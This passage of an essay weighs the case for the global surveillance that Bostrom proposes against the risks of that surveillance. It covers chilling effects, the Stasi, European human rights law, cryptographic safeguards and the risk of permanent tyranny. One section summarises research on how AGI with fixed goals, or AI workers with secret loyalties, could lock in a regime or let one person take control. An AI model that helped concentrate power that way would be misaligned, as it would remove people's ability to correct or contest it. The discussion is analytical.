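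Political opponents need privacy too, because they have to find one another and make plans before they are strong enough to act openly. The blog post *Surveillance and free expression* cites the FBI's surveillance of Martin Luther King. In 1963 the US attorney general approved taps on King's telephones because of suspected communist influence. Agents also bugged his hotel rooms, and in 1964 the bureau sent him a recording with an anonymous letter that he read as an invitation to kill himself. The post draws on the law professor Neil Richards, who thinks surveillance of people's reading and web browsing threatens freedom of thought as well as speech.

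The security expert Bruce Schneier (2018) argues more broadly, in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression*, that privacy matters most because it "allows society to progress". Moral opinion changes partly because some people break the old rules and others see that no harm follows. Several American states still criminalised gay sex in 2003, when the Supreme Court struck down their laws. If the police could have enforced those laws perfectly, few gay couples could have lived together long enough to change their neighbours' minds. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only what a very large majority strongly opposes, but that limit would have done little to protect gay couples in the 1950s.

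### Do watched people censor themselves?

It is hard to prove that surveillance silences people, because nobody can observe what they would otherwise have said. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, describes decades of doubt about these "chilling effects". The US Supreme Court dismissed lawsuits over them in 1972 and 2013, and a legal scholar who helped develop the theory admitted that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable".

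In June 2013 newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's disclosures, and millions of people learned at about the same time that the National Security Agency might be watching them online. Penney compared how often people viewed sensitive Wikipedia articles before and after that month. He used an interrupted time series, which means he fitted a trend to the earlier months and checked whether the later ones departed from it.

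Views of Wikipedia articles on 48 terrorism-related topics fell by nearly 30 per cent after the Snowden revelations, according to The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*. The longer-term trend also worsened, which suggests that the effect was more than temporary. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports that traffic fell further for topics that survey respondents considered especially private.

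Reading an encyclopedia article about a terrorist group is legal and often useful, so the drop is a real loss. But Penney counted page views rather than people, and other events could have affected the counts. He tried to rule this out by comparing the articles with other groups of articles and allowing for wars, which also change what people look up. He was also measuring a reaction to news about the surveillance. The agency had been collecting data for years before 2013, and people who didn't know about it had no reason to change what they read. People wearing cameras around their necks would know they were being watched, though some researchers expect people to get used to it.

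In a 2025 book, also called *Chilling Effects*, Penney argues that people who are watched not only fall silent but also conform to what they take to be normal behaviour. If he is right, counting the pages that people stop reading misses much of the effect.

### What the Stasi left behind

East Germany provides evidence of how prolonged surveillance affects a society. In the 1980s its secret police, the Stasi, ran about 142,000 unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) examined whether people from heavily watched counties fared worse after the regime fell.

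Simply comparing counties with more and fewer informers could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. The government in East Berlin ran almost everything else centrally, but each Stasi district office decided how to watch its own territory. As a result, some counties had far more informers than neighbours that were otherwise much alike.

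The researchers took the number of informers from the Stasi's surviving files. They followed East Germans whom a large household survey had first interviewed in 1990, and classified them by where they had lived just before the Berlin Wall fell. Informers made up 0.38 per cent of the population in the average county. A rise of one standard deviation, or about 14 more informers for every 10,000 people, lowered trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also cut a person's income by €84 a month and raised the share of time they spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points.

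The survey asked about trust in 2003 and 2008, more than a decade after the Stasi was dissolved. People from more heavily watched places were also less interested in politics and less likely to start a business. These figures come from a working paper; the journal version (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) reached the same broad conclusions.

A tenth of a standard deviation is a small effect. But every county had informers, so the study compares counties with more spying to counties with less and can't show what life would have been like with none.

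The results are harder to apply to the Panopticon. The Stasi relied on betrayal and used what it learned to keep people out of universities and jobs. A machine that ignored everything except weapons would do neither. But the Panopticon's cameras point in all directions, so people would record their friends all day whether they wanted to or not.

### Power that nobody has used yet

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit explains how a power can take away liberty before anyone uses it. He imagines a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes, but only because the master allows it, and the slave must stay in the master's favour. Pettit calls this domination, which he defines as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another person's choices. On his "republican" view, people are free only if nobody has that capacity over them.

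By this standard, people lose liberty as soon as a surveillance system is installed, even if it is held in reserve. One objection is that every police force would then dominate the public. Pettit answers that power is not arbitrary if the people subject to it can control and contest it, for example through elections and courts. His argument therefore counts against the reserve system only if citizens could not control it. The Panopticon would make control harder, because officials would be watching the voters, journalists and judges who were supposed to restrain them.

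Citizens would also have to keep control under every later government. Julian Sanchez warns about cameras that outlast the scrupulous officials who installed them. In the 1930s the Netherlands built an unusually complete population register that included people's religion, and officials used it for everyday administration. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used it to find Jews. The Nazis murdered about three-quarters of Dutch Jews, a much larger share than in Belgium or France. The register made the killing easier, though historians also point to other causes for the high death rate.

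Even without an invasion, officials misuse legal powers. The American programme that intercepts foreigners' messages has helped to uncover terrorist plots, but it also collects messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners. FBI staff may search the collection only if they can reasonably expect to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. In May 2023 the government released an opinion in which the court that supervises the programme described more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules. FBI staff had looked up 133 people arrested around the time of the protests over George Floyd's killing, and an analyst had searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

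A statute, a court and internal auditors already governed this programme. These safeguards exposed the improper searches only after they had happened. The Century Foundation's *Disparate Impact Surveillance* argues that more serious abuses come from practices that officials have approved, and that fall hardest on poorer and black communities, than from rogue employees.

### Punishing people for what they might do

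Preventive policing can mean stopping someone who has begun to build a weapon, which most legal systems already allow. In Britain, a person who prepares a terrorist act can go to prison for life, but prosecutors must prove what the accused did and intended.

Bostrom's "preemptive incarceration" would imprison people for what they are predicted to do. They could not defend themselves with an alibi, because the crime would not have happened yet. The presumption of innocence requires the state to prove guilt, but a government that imprisoned people on a 1 per cent suspicion would be asking them to prove that they would never do anything terrible.

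Quarantine is the best precedent for detaining people whom software has classified as possible mass murderers, because governments sometimes confine people who have done nothing wrong but may be carrying a deadly disease. But quarantine usually ends within weeks, and it doesn't accuse anybody of anything. A negative test can also end it sooner, and there is no comparable test for someone detained as a possible mass murderer.

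### The case for being watched

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that liberal democracies may need more surveillance as small groups gain the power to cause enormous harm. They also deny that people have a moral right to privacy that would rule this out.

Persson and Savulescu (2022) argue in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy* that there is no moral right to privacy because people can have rights only against things that others can choose to do. These include ways of getting information, such as breaking into a house, and ways of using it, such as blackmailing the owner. They say that acquiring information is not itself an action, because it happens to a person's mind, as when somebody overhears a quarrel through a thin wall. On their view, people therefore can't have a right that others not know something.

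Persson and Savulescu also think that a right to privacy would conflict with the existence of a perfectly good God who knows everything. Lundgren (2025) replies in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy* that there is no conflict. In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu stress that they reject only a moral right to privacy, and that people might still have legal rights to it.

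Their distinction between acquiring information and having it gives the Panopticon only a limited defense. Persson and Savulescu accept that people can have rights against the means used to acquire information, and those means would include making people wear a camera around their necks and arresting them for taking it off. A government would still have to justify forcing people to wear the camera. The distinction answers only the further complaint that the government would then know too much.

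The science-fiction writer David Brin argues in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that cameras will spread whatever privacy campaigners do. He therefore focuses on who can see the footage. If only the police can see it, they gain power, but if everyone can, citizens can watch the police too. In 2020 a teenager's phone video of George Floyd's death contradicted the first police account and helped convict an officer of murder.

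Mutual visibility helps less when one side is much stronger, as when citizens can only complain about misconduct by officers who have the power to arrest them. Brin's remedy also works poorly for black balls, because viewers could learn how to make the weapon from a laboratory's public video feed.

The benefits for ordinary law enforcement are easier to see. Crime also restricts liberty, for example by making people afraid to walk home at night, and recordings could clear innocent suspects. Punishments could also become milder, as Bostrom suggests. If the police catch one burglar in ten, a ten-month sentence works out to an average of one month per burglary, the same as a one-month sentence if they caught every burglar.

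However, legislators might not make that trade. Jane Bambauer's law review article *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) discusses searches, such as DNA matching, that show the police nothing unless someone's data match the details of a crime. Bambauer thinks such searches can protect privacy better than ordinary detective work, and she opposes banning them. But she fears they could lead to tyranny because they detect crime too well.

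American law criminalizes so much trivial conduct, and punishes it so severely, that people depend on the police missing most of it. If detection became nearly perfect and nothing else changed, almost everyone could go to prison and officials would choose whom to spare. Bambauer would have the courts accept the detection technology in exchange for three limits. The criminal law would cover only conduct that people generally consider heinous, penalties would fit the crime, and the police would have to enforce the law evenly. Her argument implies that a system that revealed only genuine crimes could still give a government dangerous power.

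### How structured transparency would work

Bostrom hopes that "structured transparency" could make surveillance harder to abuse. Several independent parties would have to agree before the system operated, and each official would receive only the facts they needed. Cryptography would enforce both rules. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) compares structured transparency to a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it.

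Trask and colleagues explain why this is hard to achieve with ordinary oversight. Facts come in bundles, so a person who shows a driving licence to prove their age also reveals everything else on the card. Anyone who has seen information can copy it. And an inspector who checks whether officials are misusing data usually has to see the data too, so someone has to watch the inspector.

An American bank robbery case shows how cryptography can help. To find robbers known as the High Country Bandits, the FBI collected phone companies' records of about 150,000 users who had been near at least one of three banks when it was robbed. Only one phone had been near all three, and its owner turned out to be one of the robbers. But the FBI also obtained the numbers of about 150,000 bystanders, and the public doesn't know what it did with those numbers.

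*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) presents a way for several agencies, for example three, to find a target phone number without exposing the others.

1. A central store holds the phone numbers in encrypted form. Each number is like a note in a box with three padlocks, one for each agency. The encryption includes a random element, so the same number looks different each time it appears and nobody can spot a match.
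2. Each agency in turn removes its own padlock from every box and puts on a temporary one of another kind. The other agencies' padlocks stay in place, so no agency ever sees a number.
3. The temporary padlocks always turn the same number into the same code. After all three agencies have switched, they can see that one code appears on all three lists, though they still don't know which number it stands for.
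4. If far more codes match than the agencies expected, any one of them can destroy its temporary key, and then nobody can read any of the numbers.
5. Otherwise, the agencies together unlock only the matching code and then delete their temporary keys.

When Segal and colleagues tested this on three computers with 150,000 encrypted entries, it took ten and a half minutes.

Similar methods can protect the people who order synthetic DNA. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes software that cuts each order into short pieces and scrambles them before comparing them with a scrambled list of hazards. The system splits the secret key among several servers, and in the paper's example any three of five must cooperate to use it. The manufacturer learns whether the order matches a hazard, while the database receives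 almost no information about harmless orders. In a test on 67 million units of DNA code from real orders, more than 99 per cent of the sequences passed.

Both systems run precise checks, such as whether a phone number appears on three lists. The Panopticon's software would have to detect suspicious behaviour, which is much harder to define. An officer would have to look into an innocent person's life to identify each false alarm. Analysing encrypted video of eight billion people would also take vastly more computing power than comparing phone numbers.

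### Who would hold the keys?

A government could use the bank robbery method to identify everybody who had attended three banned political meetings. The cryptography would give these dissidents no protection, even though it would fully protect passers-by. Trask and colleagues recognise the problem, and say that people should always ask for whom a flow of information is "ideal".

Segal and colleagues therefore want the rules to be public. A government could keep the details of an investigation secret, but any procedure that used the private data of people who were not suspects would have to follow laws that citizens could read and challenge.

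This is hard to reconcile with protection against black balls. Baum and colleagues designed their system so that nobody knows the full list of hazards, because publishing it could help an attacker. The Panopticon's operators would have the same reason to hide which movements and materials set off an alarm. If they hid this, citizens could not check whether someone had added printing presses to the list of weapons.

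Dividing the keys works only if the people who hold them are independent. Imagine that any three of five keyholders can authorise a search, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to an improper request. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three give in is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009, or just under 1 per cent.

If one president appoints all five keyholders and they always act together, the chance of abuse is 10 per cent, the same as with a single keyholder. Requiring all five to agree would make abuse rarer, but one stubborn or bribed keyholder could then block the search for a germ that someone planned to release that afternoon.

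On Pettit's view, a reserve system with independent keyholders would still dominate people to some extent, but less than one that a single official could switch on. Cryptography protects only the data that pass through the approved software, and a government that owned the cameras could order different software for them. Bostrom concedes that someone might subvert a well-intentioned project, or that flaws might become apparent only after it had operated normally for a while. Citizens would have more control if the equipment stopped working unless their representatives voted each year to keep it running, though frightened representatives might do so every time.

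### Would it pass a human rights test?

European human rights law offers a practical way to weigh these dangers against the need for security. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. A government may interfere with them only if the interference is provided for by law, serves a legitimate aim such as national security, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights takes the last condition to mean that the interference meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to its aim.

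In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Court applied these tests to a British bulk interception programme that Snowden had revealed. It permitted bulk interception in principle, accepting that states may need it to discover unknown threats. But it held that the intrusion becomes more serious as officials move from collecting messages to searching and reading them, and that every stage needs safeguards.

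The Court gave three reasons for finding that Britain had violated Article 8. A government minister, rather than an independent body, had authorised the interception. Warrant applications had not described the kinds of search terms officials would use. Officials had not needed prior approval within their agency for search terms linked to a particular person.

A government could design a Panopticon to meet these procedural demands, but proportionality would be a much greater obstacle. The British programme mainly targeted international communications, while the Panopticon would record everybody all the time, including at home. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the Court ruled that Russia could not require a messaging service to weaken encryption for all its users to read the messages of a few. The Panopticon would go further by letting officials see every screen.

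The Panopticon would also fail the necessity test today, because nobody has identified a black ball and governments have not taken narrower steps such as making DNA screening compulsory everywhere. The European Union's highest court set a similar standard in 2020. It allowed governments to order companies to keep everyone's phone and internet records only for a limited time, and only in response to a serious threat to national security that was "genuine and present or foreseeable". A system kept in place for decades to guard against an unknown invention would meet neither condition.

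The answer could change if people discovered how to make nuclear bombs from glass and batteries. The threat would be real and immediate, and screening sales would not stop it, so a court might accept very intrusive surveillance for as long as the danger lasted. Preemptive incarceration would probably still be illegal. The European Court allows the police to detain someone to prevent a crime only if they can identify a concrete and specific offence, and a 1 per cent forecast does not describe one. To imprison people on that basis, a government would first have to declare an emergency and suspend the right to liberty.

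## Could the remedy bring about a permanent tyranny?

People can accept an emergency power more easily if they expect they can take it back. Voters can remove the government that uses it, judges can strike it down, and as a last resort people can rebel or leave. A worldwide surveillance system under a global authority could prevent all of these. Existential risk researchers call the worst result stable totalitarianism, meaning a totalitarian regime, usually worldwide, that lasts indefinitely. They count it, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe.

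### Dark ages and permanent dystopias

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord counts a tyranny as an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of humanity's chance of a good future. It doesn't have to last for millions of years or be impossible to escape. A police state that ruled the world until some outside force wiped humanity out would qualify. If it instead collapsed and left people as able as before to build something better, Ord would call it a "dark age".

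Ord sorts dystopias by whether the people living in them want them. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, quotes his account of the "enforced" kind, in which rulers trap people in a world they would leave if they could. Ord thinks Hitler and Stalin showed that this is possible in principle, though it is unclear whether either wanted to rule the whole world or could have made his regime last. In an "undesired" dystopia, nobody likes the way things are but nobody can change them alone. In a "desired" dystopia, most people approve, perhaps because they share a mistaken ideology.

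The High-tech Panopticon could become a permanent tyranny in several ways. A dictator might seize the system and use it to crush rebels. Every government might dislike the system but keep it running, because any country that switched it off would endanger the others. Or people who had grown up without privacy might see nothing wrong with living that way.

### Why past totalitarian regimes fell

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Soviet and Chinese governments became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In excerpts on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether such regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

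In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) argues that past totalitarian regimes ended or softened in two main ways. Foreign armies defeated some. In others, a leader died and his successors believed in the system less fervently, largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could try to prevent this by keeping its future leaders ignorant of the outside world, but it would then fall behind its rivals.

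New technology could solve a dictatorship's problem of succession. Medicine might keep a dictator alive for much longer, and better surveillance or genetic screening might help him find loyal heirs. A world government would also face no outside pressure because, as Somin also warns, it would have no free neighbours. It could therefore safely keep its future leaders ignorant. Bostrom's remedy would carry both dangers, because it combines far better surveillance with an authority that no state can defy.

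Caplan also claims at the start of *The totalitarian threat* that past rulers needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants. If he is right, rulers who cared only about staying in power could be much less violent than Stalin, and fewer people would be desperate enough to resist them.

North Korea is a difficult case for Caplan's theory. The Kim family has ruled for more than 75 years beside a much richer South Korea, and power has passed from father to son twice. Isolation has made the country poor, as Caplan would expect. But Kim Jong Un has not liberalised it, even though he reportedly went to school in Switzerland.

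It is also unclear how often death ends a dictator's rule. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people didn't age. But that average covers dictators of every kind, and Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died.

### Caplan's estimates

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He admits that this involves guesswork. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he also says how his estimate would change under certain conditions.

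| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall for a thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Screening lowers the risk if parents control it but doubles it if governments do, presumably because a government might select for obedience.

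The 0.1 per cent estimate is low almost by definition, since a world government can hardly exist while all of today's countries remain independent. The 25 per cent estimate tells us more. If a world totalitarian government requires a single country, we can work out how likely Caplan must think it is that the world will unite:

0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.20, or 20 per cent.

His figures therefore imply a one-in-five chance that the world unites and, if it does, a one-in-four chance of a tyranny lasting at least a thousand years.

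In a 2008 post on Econlib, Caplan warns that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for uniting the world. He thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that "moderation and inaction are underrated". Countries that did nothing about poverty often grew rich gradually, while some that declared total war on it starved. Poverty is a weak analogy for a black ball, because a government that neglects poverty can change course later. But Caplan also thinks the dangers are small. Of all the catastrophes in the book that contains his chapter, only nuclear war gave him pause.

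### How AI could preserve a regime

The rulers Caplan describes would still depend on people, who age, change their minds and sometimes disobey. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

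1. The founders build their goals into an AI and store copies in many places. Error-correcting software keeps the copies identical.
2. AIs do all the work on which the institution depends, including policing and defence, so it no longer needs loyal people.
3. When a difficult new decision arises, the institution starts up a fresh copy of the original AI and asks what it would do. Many copies can vote, so that a random change in one of them does not matter.
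4. The institution watches everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

The surveillance in the fourth step closely resembles what Bostrom wants from the Panopticon. Finnveden and colleagues give a permanent ban on certain weapons as an example of a goal that an institution might preserve, and they cite Bostrom's 2019 paper to explain why people might want one. People could therefore create an unchangeable regime to make sure that nobody ever used a black ball, without wishing to oppress anybody.

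Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could halt any technological or philosophical progress that threatened its values. Barring alien interference, they think it more likely than not that even a trillion years is possible. They argue only that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely. People would first have to learn how to make AI reliably pursue the goals they choose, and the institution maintaining stability would need the initial support of most of the world's military and economic powers. Finnveden and colleagues add that some stability could be good, for example if it protected human rights or democracy.

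William MacAskill, who warned of "value lock-in" in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, has since broadened the idea. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he points out that rulers might remain free to change a society but never do so. He also thinks a global dictatorship after AGI need not be totalitarian, because a dictator would have no reason to spy on subjects who would never want to rebel. Most new beings would probably be AIs, whose makers could choose their preferences, and parents or governments might eventually choose children's preferences too.

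Surveillance could still help such a regime get started. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He expects leaders to have strong reasons to introduce widespread surveillance during very rapid technological change, since it could protect them from rivals and protect everyone else from easily made bioweapons. A system that people accepted as temporary protection could therefore give its operators time to make their power permanent. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add that the constitution of a global government with no rivals could last for an extremely long time.

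*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), another 80,000 Hours profile, explains how AI could free rulers from needing other people's help. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and its leaders had to persuade or pay all of them. Someone planning a coup likewise needs soldiers who will obey, or at least stand aside. AI workers and weapons could take orders from a single person, and their makers might give them secret loyalties. The freedom officers who review alarms in Bostrom's Panopticon are human, so they could refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. Replacing them with AI would make the system cheaper but easier for one person to abuse. Hadshar also describes forces that could spread power more widely, such as competition that gives many people access to equally capable AI.

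### How likely is it?

In a rewritten version of its profile, 80,000 Hours estimates the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century. It gives a 25 per cent chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone will then try to achieve it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 per cent.

An older version of the profile said the risk was much lower than Caplan's 5 per cent. But spread evenly over ten centuries, his estimate comes to about 0.5 per cent per century, close to the new figure. The agreement doesn't mean much, because small changes to each guess can greatly alter the result. Guesses of 10, 3 and 1 per cent would give about one chance in 33,000, a hundred times lower.

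80,000 Hours ranks stable totalitarianism below its top priorities because reaching it would take several unlikely steps. But in Hadshar's profile, the group says that one of the world's most pressing problems is the broader danger that a few people will use AI to take control.

### When would surveillance be worth the risk?

These risks can be weighed against the benefits of surveillance in a simple inequality. Suppose that a surveillance system reduces the chance of devastation by *a* and increases the chance of permanent tyranny by *b*. Let *D* be the loss from devastation, *T* the loss from tyranny and *C* the cost of running the system, including the liberty people lose even if nobody abuses it. If it makes sense to add these things up, the system is worth having only if

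*aD* > *bT* + *C*.

To see how this works, suppose that *a* is ten percentage points and *b* is one. A disaster that just meets Bostrom's threshold kills 1.2 billion people, after which humanity recovers. We can count a life under permanent tyranny as losing half its value, and a life under well-run surveillance as losing 0.5 per cent. For someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive, the figures are:

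- benefit: 0.10 × 1.2 billion = 120 million lives
- added risk of tyranny: 0.01 × 4 billion = 40 million lives
- running cost: 0.005 × 8 billion = 40 million lives.

The benefit is larger than the combined costs of 80 million, so this person should support the system.

A longtermist might also count the 10¹⁶ people who could live on Earth in the future. If humanity recovers from the devastation, nearly all of those people will still live, so *D* hardly changes. A permanent tyranny, however, would spoil all of their lives. The table shows the result for this case and for a black ball that would cause extinction instead. It assumes that the system itself runs for only one lifetime.

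| Who counts | Recoverable devastation | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | Benefit 120 million, cost 80 million: worth having | Benefit 800 million, cost 80 million: worth having |
| Future people as well | Benefit 120 million, cost 50 trillion: not worth having | Benefit 1,000 trillion, cost 50 trillion: worth having |

If civilization could recover from the devastation, as may be the case in Bostrom's 2019 paper, the longtermist should reject the system unless it raises the risk of tyranny by less than about one in 60 million. Torres fears that people who care about a vast future will accept almost any measure to protect it, but in this case they have the most reason to be afraid of the system.

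The system can fail the test even if the tyranny is temporary. If eight billion people were alive at any time and each lived for a century, 80 billion people would live under a thousand-year tyranny. A one-percentage-point risk of that tyranny would do as much expected harm as the loss of 400 million lives, more than three times the benefit. So someone who cared only about the next thousand years should also reject the system.

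The result does depend on humanity recovering from the devastation. If there were more than a 5 per cent chance that it would lead to extinction or a permanent collapse, the longtermist should support the system after all, because

0.10 × 0.05 × 10¹⁶ = 50 trillion lives.

Europe recovered after the Black Death killed at least a third of its people, which suggests that the world could recover from losing 15 per cent. It might not recover from losing 90 per cent. Survivors might also turn to a dictator, in which case preventing such a disaster would make tyranny less likely.

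Even when extinction is at stake, the case for the system weakens quickly as *b* rises. On Caplan's figures, uniting the world would raise the risk of a lasting tyranny from 5 to 25 per cent. If we treat that tyranny as permanent, *b* is 20 points and the added risk amounts to a loss of 1,000 trillion lives, exactly as many as the system saves. Any running cost would then mean the system does more harm than good. Bostrom's global authority would have narrower powers than a single world state, so the increase in risk might be smaller.

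A much milder but permanent loss of freedom could also outweigh a small risk of extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a strong world government that reduces the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero. It also permanently increases authoritarian control and reduces diversity, which makes the future 5 per cent less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, the world without this government has an expected value of 99, and the world with it is worth 95. The maxipok rule, which puts avoiding existential catastrophe first, would still favour the government, because it prevents extinction and its authoritarianism is too mild to count as such a catastrophe.

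The running cost, by contrast, hardly matters to a longtermist if the alternative is extinction. Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, say that one prominent longtermist argument "overshoots" because it implies that governments should reduce existential risk even if the present generation must make extreme sacrifices. They think democratic governments should instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

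A fair test would also compare the system with narrower measures. If DNA screening, vaccines and air filters could remove six of the ten percentage points of risk, the Panopticon would remove only the other four. Its benefit to people now alive would be 0.04 × 1.2 billion, or 48 million lives, which is less than its harm of 80 million lives.

### Would a careful project prevent a worse one?

Bostrom hopes that a careful system built in calm times would preempt a reckless one built in a crisis. Suppose that a system built in panic would have a 20 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and a careful one only 5 per cent. Governments would build the reckless system only if a crisis came, but they would run the risks of the careful one either way. Building it early therefore reduces the risk only if the chance of such a crisis is above

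0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25, or 25 per cent.

If the chance of a crisis is only 10 per cent, building the careful system raises the risk of tyranny from 2 per cent to 5 per cent.

Bostrom's reply also depends on a careful system staying careful when people become frightened. In 1978 the US Congress created a special court to approve the surveillance of suspected foreign agents, after investigations exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies. Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without that court's approval. The existing system of court approval did not prevent this emergency programme. A leader who inherited the Panopticon in a crisis would already have the cameras and would only need to remove the safeguards.

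The reply is stronger if a crisis is likely and governments would certainly respond with universal surveillance, because refusing to prepare would not then keep people free. But governments could still prepare the safeguards first, by drafting laws that expire automatically and choosing independent keyholders, without installing the cameras. Bostrom would object that governments might have only days to build the rest of the system. The objection is good if a black ball would appear that suddenly, but it doesn't show that one would.

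### Is some added risk worth accepting?

Bostrom also suggests that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting, and the inequality shows that he could be right. With the numbers above, someone who counts only people now alive could accept up to two percentage points of added risk to prevent a recoverable disaster.

Bostrom would find this harder to justify by his own maxipok rule. A disaster that killed 1.2 billion people but left humanity able to recover would still be an "OK outcome" in his technical sense, while a permanent tyranny would not. Anyone who followed the rule strictly would therefore not accept even the smallest increase in the risk of permanent tyranny to prevent such a disaster.

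Bostrom can answer that maxipok is only a rule of thumb and that the deaths of a billion people matter in themselves. Both points are reasonable, but he would then be defending the system for the sake of people alive at the time. He could appeal to the vast future only if the black ball threatened extinction or permanent collapse.

### What nobody can estimate

Researchers can measure parts of the ongoing harm from surveillance, for example by studying how the Stasi's informers affected trust and incomes in East Germany. They have much less evidence about the risks on either side. Nobody has seen a black ball, so nobody knows how likely one is or how much of the danger surveillance would remove. No world government has ever existed, and no modern totalitarian regime has lasted for a century, so researchers can't reliably estimate how often such governments would become permanent tyrannies.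 Even the direction of some effects is uncertain. Ord notes that AI could help rulers monitor everyone, while encrypted messages could help people organise against them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists two open questions among others: how to avoid authoritarianism and lock-in, and how little intervention in other countries, such as AI-enabled surveillance, would keep the world stable. It suggests that if a US national AI project succeeded, people could leave the second question to future superintelligent machines. But whoever controlled those machines would already have the kind of power that makes a permanent tyranny possible.

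80,000 Hours says it doesn't know how to weigh the benefits of stronger global institutions against the danger that a totalitarian movement might capture them. This uncertainty favours waiting if a disaster would be recoverable, because people could rebuild but might never escape the tyranny. If a black ball could cause extinction, waiting could be just as irreversible as building the institutions.

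## Can the threat of extinction justify suspending ordinary rights?

Expected value calculations treat the violation of a person's rights as one harm to weigh among others. But many people think it is wrong to torture a prisoner or bomb a city full of civilians even if this would save more lives than it took. Some of them still allow an exception to prevent a large enough disaster, a view philosophers call threshold deontology. This view gives people who reject longtermist arithmetic another way to justify emergency measures, since few disasters could be larger than extinction.

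### Walzer and the bombing of German cities

The best-known account of such exceptions comes from the American political philosopher Michael Walzer. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) borrows Winston Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency" for a danger that is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". A distant catastrophe doesn't qualify, nor does an ordinary military defeat, even an imminent one.

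Walzer's example is Britain between the summers of 1940 and 1942. France had fallen, Hitler's armies were winning everywhere, and Britain could attack Germany only with bombers, which could fly effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that of the planes that managed to attack their targets, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point, so the smallest target they could reasonably aim at was a fairly large city. Walzer thinks a Nazi victory would have been so terrible that British leaders were justified in deliberately bombing civilians if they had no other way to prevent it.

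He doesn't think this made the bombing innocent. The people in the cities still had their rights, and the leaders violated those rights. He writes that a leader in that position must "accept the burdens of criminality".

Critics find Walzer inconsistent for defending rights firmly and then allowing leaders to override them. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, replies that the exception is narrow and fits the value Walzer places on political communities. Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, thinks Walzer was exploring what happens when the stakes become too high for ordinary restraints to work, not proposing to change the laws of war. On that reading, a government could not cite him as authority for a new legal power.

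Even in Walzer's best case, the exceptional measure outlasted the emergency. By July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that the Soviet and American war efforts had opened other ways to win. The bombing went on for almost three more years, and most of the roughly 300,000 Germans it killed died after the emergency had passed. Allied bombers destroyed Dresden in February 1945, when the war was nearly won.

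Walzer also denies that the United States faced a supreme emergency when it bombed Hiroshima. American officials said the atomic bomb would prevent a much greater slaughter. Walzer answers that the Americans themselves were threatening that slaughter, by firebombing Japanese cities and insisting on unconditional surrender, and that they should have tried to negotiate first. By the same reasoning, a government that funds research into a catastrophic weapon would have to stop the research before demanding emergency powers to keep the weapon from its citizens.

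### Emergencies without an enemy

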